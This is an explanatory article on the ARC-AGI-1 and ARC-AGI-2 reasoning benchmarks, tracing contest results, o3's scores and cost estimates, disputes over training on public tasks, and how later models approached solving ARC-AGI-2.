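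Chollet was impressed with the method but had two reservations about what it showed. First, Cole had trained his model in advance on millions of generated puzzles, whereas a child needs none, and some of those puzzles were bound to overlap with the test. Second, Chollet considered test-time training "effectively a form of program synthesis", because he saw a language model as a store of millions of small learned programs, a few of which fine-tuning combines to fit the task.

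That may be a fair description of what happens inside the network, but it stretches the term. If program synthesis includes adjusting a neural network's weights until its answers are right, as well as searching for an explicit program, it is hard to think of a successful system that wouldn't count, and the claim that ARC needs program synthesis has almost no content.

### Writing a program or drawing the answer

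Greenblatt's system wrote a program and ran it, an approach researchers call induction. Cole's system produced the answer grid directly, without stating the rule, which they call transduction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two by training two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter language model on the same artificial puzzles. One copy learned to write Python programs and the other to write grids.

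To make those puzzles, the researchers wrote 160 programs by hand. Each program solved one of the public training tasks and could generate new inputs for it. The researchers then used OpenAI's models to mix and vary these programs. The final collection, which included some material from other sources, had about 400,000 puzzles.

On the public evaluation tasks, the program-writing model scored 38%, and the grid-writing model scored 43% with test-time training. In earlier experiments with smaller training sets, the two kinds of model had mostly solved different puzzles. This pattern held when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, so it was not due to luck. Program-writing models were better at counting and at rules with several steps, while grid-writing models were better at judgements that are easy to see but hard to code, such as whether a shape is more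 horizontal or more vertical.

The two approaches are simple to combine because only the programs can be checked against the examples. The system of Li and colleagues first sampled up to 20,000 programs and kept those that reproduced all the examples. If any survived, it used their answer. Otherwise it used the grid-writing model, which always gives an answer. The combination scored 56.75%. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong answer on the test.

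Akyürek and colleagues then applied their stronger test-time training to the grid-writing model of Li and colleagues. This raised the model's score on the puzzles that the program-writing model could solve from 42.2% to 73.5%. The two models had therefore solved different puzzles partly because the grid-writing model was weak. They still differed somewhat in which puzzles they solved, and the two teams' joint system reached 62.8% on the public evaluation tasks, slightly above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues had measured for average online workers.

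Li and colleagues considered whether training on 400,000 puzzles was cheating on a test of learning from a few examples. They argued that their real training data was the 160 handwritten programs and the rest was computation. This answers the concern about the amount of data better than the concern about where the system's knowledge came from. They conceded that the system starts from knowledge people wrote into those programs and gains no skill from solving new puzzles.

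### The results, and a problem with the test

The contest closed in November with 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. Nobody reached 85%, but ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on the private tasks had risen from 33% to 55.5% in five months. MindsAI achieved the top score but could not win because it chose not to publish its code. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The difference between the two scores is too small to be meaningful on a test of 100 tasks.

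| System | How it worked | Public evaluation | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 9% | 5% (semi-private) |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o writing programs | 42% | 43% (semi-private) |
| Li and Akyürek teams | Programs and test-time training | 62.8% | 47.5% (semi-private) |
| Jeremy Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with evolutionary search | 58.5% | 53.6% (semi-private) |
| ARChitects | Test-time training | – | 53.5% (private) |
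| MindsAI | Test-time training | – | 55.5% (private) |

The Li and Akyürek teams' joint system scored 15 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones, so it matched average human workers only on the public tasks. To run offline on Kaggle's hardware, Li and colleagues had to cut their system down to a few hundred programs per puzzle and drop test-time training, and it scored 19% on the private tasks.

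The organisers were surprised that the two leaderboards stayed so close. Entries that used the large commercial models could spend about 1,000 times as much on computing as the Kaggle entries, but the best of them did no better than small models that trained on each puzzle. The ARChitects later improved their method, and *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) reported 71.6% on the public evaluation tasks for about two cents a task. The winners of the 2025 contest also built on the ARChitects' entry, according to Chollet and colleagues.

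The 2019 forecast that pretraining alone would not be enough held through 2024, as no large model came near these scores by answering directly. But the ARChitects' system, a neural network that wrote out grids, was evidence against the view that neural networks would fail at ARC whatever they did at test time.

It was unclear how much any of these scores meant. ARC Prize went back to the entries from the 2020 contest and found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, all of them using some variant of brute-force search. The best single entry had solved only about 21%. The pooled figure overstates what brute force could have scored, because no one in 2020 could have known which of the hundreds of programs to trust on a given puzzle. Even so, search without any learning was enough to solve nearly half of a test that was supposed to require intelligence, and ARC Prize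 concluded that a large share of the tasks carried little information about general intelligence.

Another flaw was that the same 100 private tasks had been in use since 2019, and teams had submitted about 10,000 entries against them. Teams could learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score, so some of the progress may have been overfitting. The organisers planned to address these problems in a new set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

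### The first reasoning model

In September 2024, while the contest was still running, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini. These were the first of its reasoning models. Within about a day, the organisers had run both with the same simple prompt that they used for other models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the scores:

| Model | Minutes per task | Semi-private | Public evaluation |
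|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |

OpenAI's o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4o's score but did only about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered in less than a tenth of the time. On the semi-private set, o1-preview led Claude by four points, or four tasks. The gains from o1 had been much larger on difficult mathematics and programming problems.

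ARC Prize took this as support for its view. It granted that a long chain of thought helps a model adapt by letting it combine things it has learned instead of reproducing one of them. But it thought o1 had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and would do well when familiar patterns of reasoning were enough but still struggle with puzzles that called for new ones. It also noticed that in OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest, as in Greenblatt's results, accuracy rose by a steady amount each time the computing power was multiplied. ARC Prize doubted that anyone could get far by increasing computing power in this way. It estimated that a system would have to generate more than 100 million programs per task to beat ARC-AGI-1 by sampling them.

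Knoop was more enthusiastic when he announced the contest results in December. He called o1 the biggest leap in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019, and wrote that progress toward AGI was "no longer stalled". He still thought new ideas were needed, because the benchmark had survived five months of scrutiny with $1 million on offer. He considered this a strong sign that the solution did not yet exist. That month, OpenAI's next reasoning model passed 85% on the semi-private tasks.

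## December 2024: o3's 87.5% and what it cost

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI ended a series of daily announcements by previewing a reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize had tested it in advance and presented the scores on the company's livestream. OpenAI later released a different model under the same name, so ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview.

ARC Prize tested o3 on its 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). At OpenAI's direction, it ran each set once with six samples (full attempts) per task and once with 1,024.

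| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | – |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | – |

The best earlier score on the semi-private tasks was 53.6%. The six-sample run cost less than the $10,000 that ARC Prize allowed, so its 75.7% ranked first on the public leaderboard. The 1,024-sample run passed 85% but cost far more than the limit. It used about 172 times as much computing power as the six-sample run and scored 12 percentage points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling of compute. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling with GPT-4o, though from a much lower starting point.

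Chollet wrote that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. On the public evaluation tasks, it scored well above the average online worker. But its 87.5% on the semi-private tasks was about ten points below the scores Chollet and colleagues report for the two people who tested the private set.

### One test, three price tags

OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. It has changed the model twice. The dollar figures below follow from the token counts:

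| Date of estimate | Model whose price was used | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported the March revision, which raised the estimate for the bigger run from about $3,000 a task to perhaps $30,000. The whole increase came from replacing o1's price per token with o1-pro's, which was ten times as high, as Willison pointed out when o1-pro came out. None of these figures is what OpenAI itself paid to run the model.

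Whether o3 met the $10,000 limit, which covered both task sets together, depends on the price used. ARC Prize first put the cost of the six-sample runs at $2,012 for the semi-private tasks and $6,677 for the public ones (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*), or about $8,700 in total. At the o3-pro price, the same tokens would cost about $11,600.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. By its latest estimate, o3-preview cost about five times as much as a person when it used six samples and about 900 times as much when it used 1,024.

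### What o3 did with all those tokens

OpenAI said little about how o3 worked. Chollet suggested, in what he labelled speculation, that it searched through possible chains of thought while it worked on a puzzle, perhaps in the way that DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. AlphaZero explores some lines of play, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and spends more effort on the promising lines. In o3, the lines would be sequences of reasoning steps, and a second model would judge them. Chollet thought one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore a huge number of paths and back out of dead ends.

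Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) that o3 was probably a single language model, trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding it for successful attempts), that wrote many separate chains of thought and gave the most common answer. He thought there was no need to assume a search.

The token counts fit Lambert's account well. Dividing 57 million tokens by 1,024 samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for one chain of thought. The six-sample run on the same tasks also comes to 56,000 per sample. So the extra computing power went into more attempts of the same length, and the high token totals are not evidence of a tree search. Some kind of search could still have happened within each attempt. ARC Prize later wrote in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that OpenAI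 had told it to set the number of samples separately from the model's usual reasoning effort.

Chollet's guess mattered to him because he had long recommended using deep learning to guide a search over programs. He saw o3 as a version of this, with chains of thought as the programs. But he acknowledged an important difference, which is that a chain of thought can't be run. Greenblatt's system could test its Python programs on the examples, while a model has to judge whether a chain of thought is any good, and it may judge wrongly on unfamiliar puzzles.

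### The dispute over the training set

ARC Prize labeled the model "tuned" on its chart. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize had no further details and had not tested a version without this training.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that the test was within the rules but thought that OpenAI had given a misleading impression of it. He wrote that an average viewer of the livestream might have thought that o3 attempted the puzzles without training on similar ones, as a person would, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the confusion by saying that the company had not targeted the test. Marcus also quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that models close to AGI would no longer need training on a specific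 task. Marcus thought the most important missing result was a score for the same model without the ARC puzzles in its training, and he reported that Chollet agreed it would have been worth having.

Chollet responded to the complaint that o3 had trained on ARC puzzles by saying that the public training set is meant for that. An OpenAI employee said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no extra tuning for them at the end of training. Some competitors in the 2024 contest had gone much further, training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles.

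That answers any charge of cheating, but we still don't know how many of the 87.5 points depended on the training. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the semi-private tasks were hidden, but it could have learned the format and some of the ideas the designers used most often. Learning the format alone is not enough, at least for a small model. The one Akyürek and colleagues used had learned it well and still scored poorly before test-time training. Earlier commercial models had probably seen public tasks too, so they were not a clean comparison either.

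### Reasons to doubt that o3 was general intelligence

Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" but did not think it was AGI, because it still failed on some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks. One of these only requires the solver to draw lines between single blue squares and, where a line crosses a rectangle, turn the rectangle blue.

A more fundamental objection came from Lab42, which had run the ARCathons. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ARC puzzles have two features that make them unusually easy to solve by trial and error:

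1. Every rule is a combination of a small, fixed set of operations based on core knowledge. The solver never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the hardest part of solving one.
2. The solver can check a rule against the examples before it submits an answer, so wrong guesses cost only computing time.

In most problems outside mathematics and puzzles, wrong attempts have consequences. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver cannot try a thousand ways of taking a corner. A simulation can help only if we already understand the situation well enough to build one. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power, and that "massive trialling" could not be a basis for AGI. They proposed instead testing systems in a wide variety of simulated worlds, such as Mars or a universe with four dimensions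 of space.

Their criticism of the benchmark is stronger than their criticism of o3. ARC Prize itself reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could now score 81% on the private tasks, so a high score did not require anything like o3. But their account of how o3 worked relied on Chollet's guess that it used search. o3 also scored 75.7% with only six samples, which is hard to call massive trialling unless it tried a great many rules within each chain of thought.

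Melanie Mitchell asked in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* whether o3 had found the abstract ideas that the puzzles were meant to test. She compared it to a neural network that learned to play the video game Breakout very well without learning what a paddle was, and did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. Mitchell wanted to see o3 tested on variations of the same puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings. She, Beger, Fu and other colleagues later did some of this testing in *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*. In one case, o3 answered a puzzle about top and bottom correctly, but the rule it stated did not mention top or bottom and failed on two of the examples.

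Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had tested the early language models, thought o3's failures had more to do with perception than with reasoning. Writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he found that o3 did worse on puzzles with larger grids, whereas grid size made no difference to the human participants in H-ARC. If larger grids needed harder reasoning, people should have struggled with them too. This is decent evidence that some of the failures were not failures of reasoning, but they could also come from something other than perception, since a larger grid gives a model more cells to write out and one wrong cell fails the task.

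### The o3 that customers could use

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, together with a smaller model called o4-mini. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the scores at the low and medium reasoning settings. The scores at the high setting come from ARC Prize's later comparison, in about June. All are for the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
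|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | 58.7% |

In April, the released o3 at its high setting answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to count this as a score because o3 tended to answer the easier tasks first. The later score was 60.8%, so 82% would have been an overestimate.

The released o3 scored at least 15 points lower than o3-preview had with six samples. OpenAI gave ARC Prize several reasons to expect different results. The released o3 was a different model that could also take images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had less test-time compute available. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though it had probably been exposed to some indirectly. All of this changed at once, so the drop does not measure how much the ARC training set had contributed to o3-preview's score.

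The result does put a limit on the critics' worry. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and a reasoning model with no direct training on the puzzles scored about 61%, for $0.50 a task. Most of the jump from GPT-4o to o3-preview therefore did not need that training. (On the new ARC-AGI-2, released a month earlier, o3 scored below 3% at the low and medium settings.)

### What was left of the 2019 claim

Later scores supported the forecast that more pretraining alone would fail. In mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5% without extended reasoning and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4%, about the same as GPT-4o a year before and less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that the latest base models (those without adaptation at test time) still did poorly, but it gave no figures. The examples of base models on its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* are GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, both from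 early 2025, so there is little published evidence about the newest ones.

Pretraining may still have contributed a lot to o3, and the forecast did not rule that out. Based on o3's cost, Lambert suspected that OpenAI had built it on a larger base model than the one it used for o1.

The results of the 2024 contest had already cast doubt on the prediction that neural networks would fail whatever they did at test time, and o3's score of 87.5% refuted it.

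Whether ARC requires program synthesis depends on what counts as a program. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o3 wrote out the answer grid without first writing code and checking it against the examples. If program synthesis means searching for a program that a computer can run, ARC did not require it. Chollet could say ARC did only by counting a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language. Almost any system that reasons its way to an answer would then qualify, which is also the problem with his description of test-time training.

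It is less clear whether o3 was a victory for scaling. Chollet wrote that its improvement over the GPT models "proves that architecture is everything", and that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. ARC Prize later said that o3-preview marked the end of scaling "exclusively through pre-training". On this reading, progress needed a new idea, as the organisers had said it would.

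Lambert thought OpenAI had found that it could keep improving a model with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as it had earlier with more pretraining. He thought the simplest explanation of o3, which came about three months after o1-preview, was that it used the same architecture and training method on a larger scale. The rapid rise in scores is consistent with this. In figures from Mike Knoop that Lambert reprinted, o1 scored 32% on its high setting, o1 Pro scored about 50%, and o3 scored 76% and 87%.

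Chollet was right that the methods of 2019 to 2023 had not been enough. But there was no public evidence that o3 had a new architecture, in the usual sense of network design. The known differences were in how OpenAI trained the model and how much computation it used on each question. Greenblatt had also got about half of o3's best score from GPT-4o by using more computing power and filtering the programs it wrote.

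The designers had also underestimated how quickly this could happen. Six months after Chollet told Patel that nobody yet knew how to get models to do this kind of work at test time, OpenAI had a model that could do it on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize had estimated in September that this would take 100 million programs per task, but the model needed only about a thousand chains of thought because each attempt was much better than those the estimate was based on. The Foundation's 2026 paper describes test-time compute as a second scaling paradigm.

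### How the price came down

In December 2025, a year after the o3 announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a task. o3-preview had scored 87.5% at about $4,500 a task, and Vahdati and colleagues calculated that the cost had fallen 390-fold. The fall would be about 300-fold using ARC Prize's first estimate of o3-preview's cost, and almost 3,000-fold using its March 2025 estimate.

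Vahdati and colleagues thought the fall in cost probably came mostly from running fewer samples in parallel, not from better algorithms. They did not have a sample count for GPT-5.2 Pro, but o3-preview's own results make the idea plausible. Cutting its samples from 1,024 to six reduced the cost from $4,560 to about $26 a task, a factor of 175. The remaining drop from $26 to $11.64 is only a factor of about two.

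But that comparison leaves out the scores. With six samples, o3-preview got 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher for less than half the money, so running fewer samples cannot be the whole explanation. Pricing could explain some of the rest. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80% "for the very same model", as Willison (2025) reported, and an OpenAI employee credited improvements in the software that ran it.

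Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% at $0.17 a task, nine points higher than o3-preview's six-sample run and about 150 times cheaper. Taking one sample instead of six could cut the cost by at most a factor of six if the chains of thought stayed the same length. The remaining factor of 25 must come from cheaper tokens, shorter chains or both, and the model had to be good enough to score higher despite these savings. Some of the improvement may also come from training on ARC-like puzzles, as the ARC Prize Foundation later suspected.

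By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% for $1.88 per task. Vahdati and colleagues estimated that a person's time costs $0.30 to $0.60 per task. They wrote that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much for comparable performance, although Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than a person by their own figures.

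## March 2025: ARC-AGI-2 and its first scores

François Chollet and his collaborators started work on a successor to ARC-AGI-1 in late 2021, three years before o3-preview scored above 85% on the original. ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. That spring, every system for which ARC Prize published a full score got 5% or less, including models that had solved half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

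### Repairing ARC-AGI-1

The most obvious fault of ARC-AGI-1 was that search without learning could solve many of its tasks (the 2020 entries together solved 49 of the 100 private ones). According to Vahdati and colleagues, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, so the programs that solve them are short, and a fast computer can find them by trial and error. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in 2020, and designed the new tasks to need longer programs.

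The old sets also differed in difficulty, so ARC Prize matched the new ones on average human accuracy, to within one percentage point. The new sets may still not be equally hard for a machine, which may have trouble with things that people hardly notice, such as the size of a grid.

Another complaint was that ARC-AGI-1 revealed little about very weak or very strong solvers. Weak systems scored points on tasks that brute force could solve, while able people easily scored more than 97%, so the test could not separate solvers above that level. ARC Prize wanted fewer trivial tasks and a wider range of difficulty among the rest.

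The organisers used the semi-private set for the live leaderboard of the 2025 contest. They scored entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed, to limit leaks about its tasks.

### What the new tasks ask for

ARC-AGI-2 tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts than the old ones. ARC Prize describes four kinds of difficulty:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
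- **Steps that build on each other.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went. Nobody can say where the fifth belongs without placing the first four.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, but a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline decides which side.
- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle.** Some shapes stand for something else, and the solver has to work out what.

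A public task with the identifier e3721c99 belongs to the last kind. Here is an invented miniature of it, with dots for the background and 5 for grey:

```
    example input           example output

1 1 1 . 3 3 3 3 3       1 1 1 . 3 3 3 3 3
  1 . 1 . 3 . 3 . 3       1 . 1 . 3 . 3 . 3
  1 1 1 . 3 3 3 3 3       1 1 1 . 3 3 3 3 3
  . . . . . . . . .       . . . . . . . . .
  5 5 5 . . 5 5 5 5       3 3 3 . . 1 1 1 1
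  5 . 5 . . 5 . . 5       3 . 3 . . 1 . . 1
  5 5 5 . . 5 5 5 5       3 3 3 . . 1 1 1 1
  5 . 5 . . . . . .       3 . 3 . . . . . .
  5 5 5 . . . . . .       3 3 3 . . . . . .

     test input

  4 4 4 4 4 . 8 8 8
  4 . 4 . 4 . 8 . 8
  4 4 4 4 4 . 8 8 8
  . . . . . . . . .
  5 5 5 . 5 5 5 5 5
  5 . 5 . 5 . . . 5
  5 5 5 . 5 . . . 5
  5 . 5 . 5 . . . 5
  5 5 5 . 5 5 5 5 5
```

The shapes in the top three rows are a key that matches colours to numbers of holes. In the example, colour 1 goes with one hole and colour 3 with two. The grey shape on the left has two holes, so it turns into 3s. The one on the right has one wide hole, so it turns into 1s. The test has a different key, in which two holes mean 4 and one hole means 8, so the left shape becomes 4s and the right shape becomes 8s.

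A solver can easily infer the wrong rule here, such as "give the bigger grey shape the colour of the bigger shape in the key". That rule works in the example but fails in the test, where the shape with one hole is the bigger one. A real task has several examples, which help to rule out rules that fit only by coincidence.

The program that won the 2020 contest would have little chance of solving this puzzle, because it looked for one chain of whole-grid operations that worked on every example. Recolouring all the grey cells at once gives both shapes the same colour. Recolouring shapes with two holes to colour 3 works in the example but not in the test. A correct program has to separate the objects, count the holes in each, read the key into a small table and look up every grey shape in it. A chain of grid operations can't store those counts or that table. A programmer could add a special operation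 for keys made of holes, but it would be useless for the next puzzle. In another public task, which Ciro Santilli explains on a personal website, the number of cells of a colour on one side of a line sets the spacing of that colour on the other side, so three cells on the left become a cell in every third column on the right.

### Did the models misunderstand the symbols or misread the grid?

ARC Prize studied reasoning models on tasks like e3721c99 and found that they checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and noticed which elements were connected, but never treated a shape as a symbol for something else. The same models could reliably find and apply the rules when a task had only one or a few that applied to the whole grid.

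That diagnosis may overestimate how well the models see the grid. Ray, in *Building an ARC-2 Solver*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct rule for e3721c99 and asked it only to apply it. With the grid written as digits, the model got almost every object wrong except those without holes. When it also received a clear image and had to describe its plan in words first, its answer improved to 92.4% similarity with the correct grid, which is still a failure under ARC's rules. Its descriptions showed that it miscounted holes and merged separate shapes. This was one person's experiment on one puzzle, but ARC Prize had used that puzzle to show that models cannot interpret symbols, and the model failed it even with the symbols explained.

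Larger grids may have lowered the scores too. Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, took 39 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that o1-mini had solved on its first try and doubled every row and column. The rule behind each task stayed essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. ARC-AGI-2 has both larger grids and harder rules than ARC-AGI-1, so we can't tell from a low score alone which change caused it.

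### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested 407 people in San Diego, in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025, to find out which candidate tasks people could solve. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. Each received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for every task solved. Of their 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, 62% were correct.

ARC Prize included a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. It reports that nine or ten people attempted each task on average. The statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore follows from how ARC Prize chose the tasks. It does not mean that a typical person could solve them all, or that any individual has.

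Two successes in ten is a low bar. If ten people tried a task that only one person in ten could solve, it would still have about a 26% chance of being included. The rule was also lenient about what counted as solving. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test input, and a person had to get only one of them right, while an AI system has to get them all. ARC Prize adds that two outside testers "completed" every task in the evaluation sets, which would meet the stricter standard if it means that they got every input right.

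Individuals averaged well below 100%, though ARC Prize has published several different figures. The launch announcement gives 60%. The online task repository, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives 66% for the public evaluation set. The technical paper gives 66% or 75%, depending on whether one averages over attempts or tasks, and does not make clear how many easy training tasks those figures include.

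All of these figures probably understate what the participants could have done with more patience. ARC Prize counted any task that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn the most by skipping anything that looked hard.

At the launch, ARC Prize wrote that the new tasks kept "the same relative ease for humans", and compared its human average of 60% with 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1. But the 64.2% is the three-attempt average from LeGris and colleagues, and their two-attempt average was 60.2%. The new tasks are probably harder, because the people tested in San Diego scored no higher than the online workers in that study despite having much more to gain from each correct answer. In its technical paper, ARC Prize says that people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, whereas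 every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought.

The ARC Prize Foundation later put the average solving time at about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. This tenfold gap is hard to reconcile with the published measurements. The San Diego study found an average of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds, and participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues needed about three minutes even for fairly easy ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

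Participants' results had no clear statistical relationship with their jobs, programming skill or mathematical background. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. At the least, people did not seem to need technical training to solve them.

### The first scores

The table combines the launch results with those that ARC Prize published in April for o4-mini and the released version of o3. All ARC-AGI-2 scores for AI systems are from the semi-private set.

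| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Base model | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning model | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| o1-pro | Reasoning model | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Reasoning model | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| o4-mini (low) | Reasoning model | 21% | 1.6% | $0.05 |
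| o4-mini (medium) | Reasoning model | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| o3 (low) | Reasoning model | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| o3 (medium) | Reasoning model | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| ARChitects, 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| Average participant | Human | 60.2% | 60% | $17 |

Other base models also scored close to zero. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at less than half a cent a task.

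These scores can't reliably rank systems, because one task out of 120 is worth 0.8 points and ARC Prize treats anything below 5% as likely noise. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May table. The May table also includes Wind's 2020 search program. It scored 1.6%, more than R1 or o1-pro, even though ARC Prize had removed the old tasks that such programs could solve.

At their high settings, o3 answered 15 of the 120 tasks and got one right, and o4-mini answered 11 and got two right. As on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize did not count these runs as scores. One aim of ARC-AGI-2 had been to give more information than ARC-AGI-1, but ARC Prize acknowledged that ARC-AGI-1 was still the more sensitive test and that ARC-AGI-2 would be more useful for later models.

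Part of o3's fall from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2 came from the way the new test was designed. ARC Prize had studied what reasoning models got wrong and built tasks around those weaknesses, and almost any system will do badly on a test made that way. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the ARC-AGI-1 results did not reflect real ability. They do show that a model could do about as well as an average person on the old puzzles and still fail nearly all of a new set on which people averaged 60%. ARC Prize looks for such failures because it defines progress towards AGI by the tasks that remain easy for people and hard for machines, and it will consider AGI reached when nobody can find any more of them.

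### Why the leaderboard now shows cost

From March 2025, ARC Prize reported a cost with every score and changed its leaderboard to plot score against cost per task. As with the hardware limit in the offline contest, the reason was that a score alone doesn't show whether a system used brute-force search or found the rule quickly. ARC Prize chose cost as the measure of efficiency because it was the easiest to compare between people and machines.

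This was a change from Chollet's 2019 formula, which left out computing power. Dollars are only a rough measure of computing power, because a company can cut its price without changing the model, as OpenAI did with o3 that June, and because the cost per task excludes training.

The human cost figure is also inexact. ARC Prize calculated $17 a task from what it had paid participants, including show-up fees set to attract enough people (only 70% of those who registered came). It thought the true minimum was probably $2 to $5 a task.

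Most of the AI systems already cost far less than $17 a task, and R1 cost about a two-hundredth of that, but they got almost nothing right. Cost mattered more for systems like o3-preview, which ARC Prize thought might reach 15–20% if it spent thousands of dollars on each task. The offline contest ruled out such spending by limiting each entry to about $50 worth of computing for 240 tasks. That is 21 cents a task, roughly a tenth of ARC Prize's lowest estimate for a person.

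## Mid-2025 to 2026: how ARC-AGI-2 was solved

Commercial models took about a year to solve ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.9% on the semi-private tasks in April 2025, and its GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% in April 2026. In December 2026, the organisers of the offline contest announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks.

### Commercial models go from 3% to 96%

The table shows how scores on the semi-private tasks rose. The figures since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. Most of the earlier ones come from ARC Prize (2025) and Vahdati and colleagues, and the GPT-5.1 score comes from IntuitionLabs.

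| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
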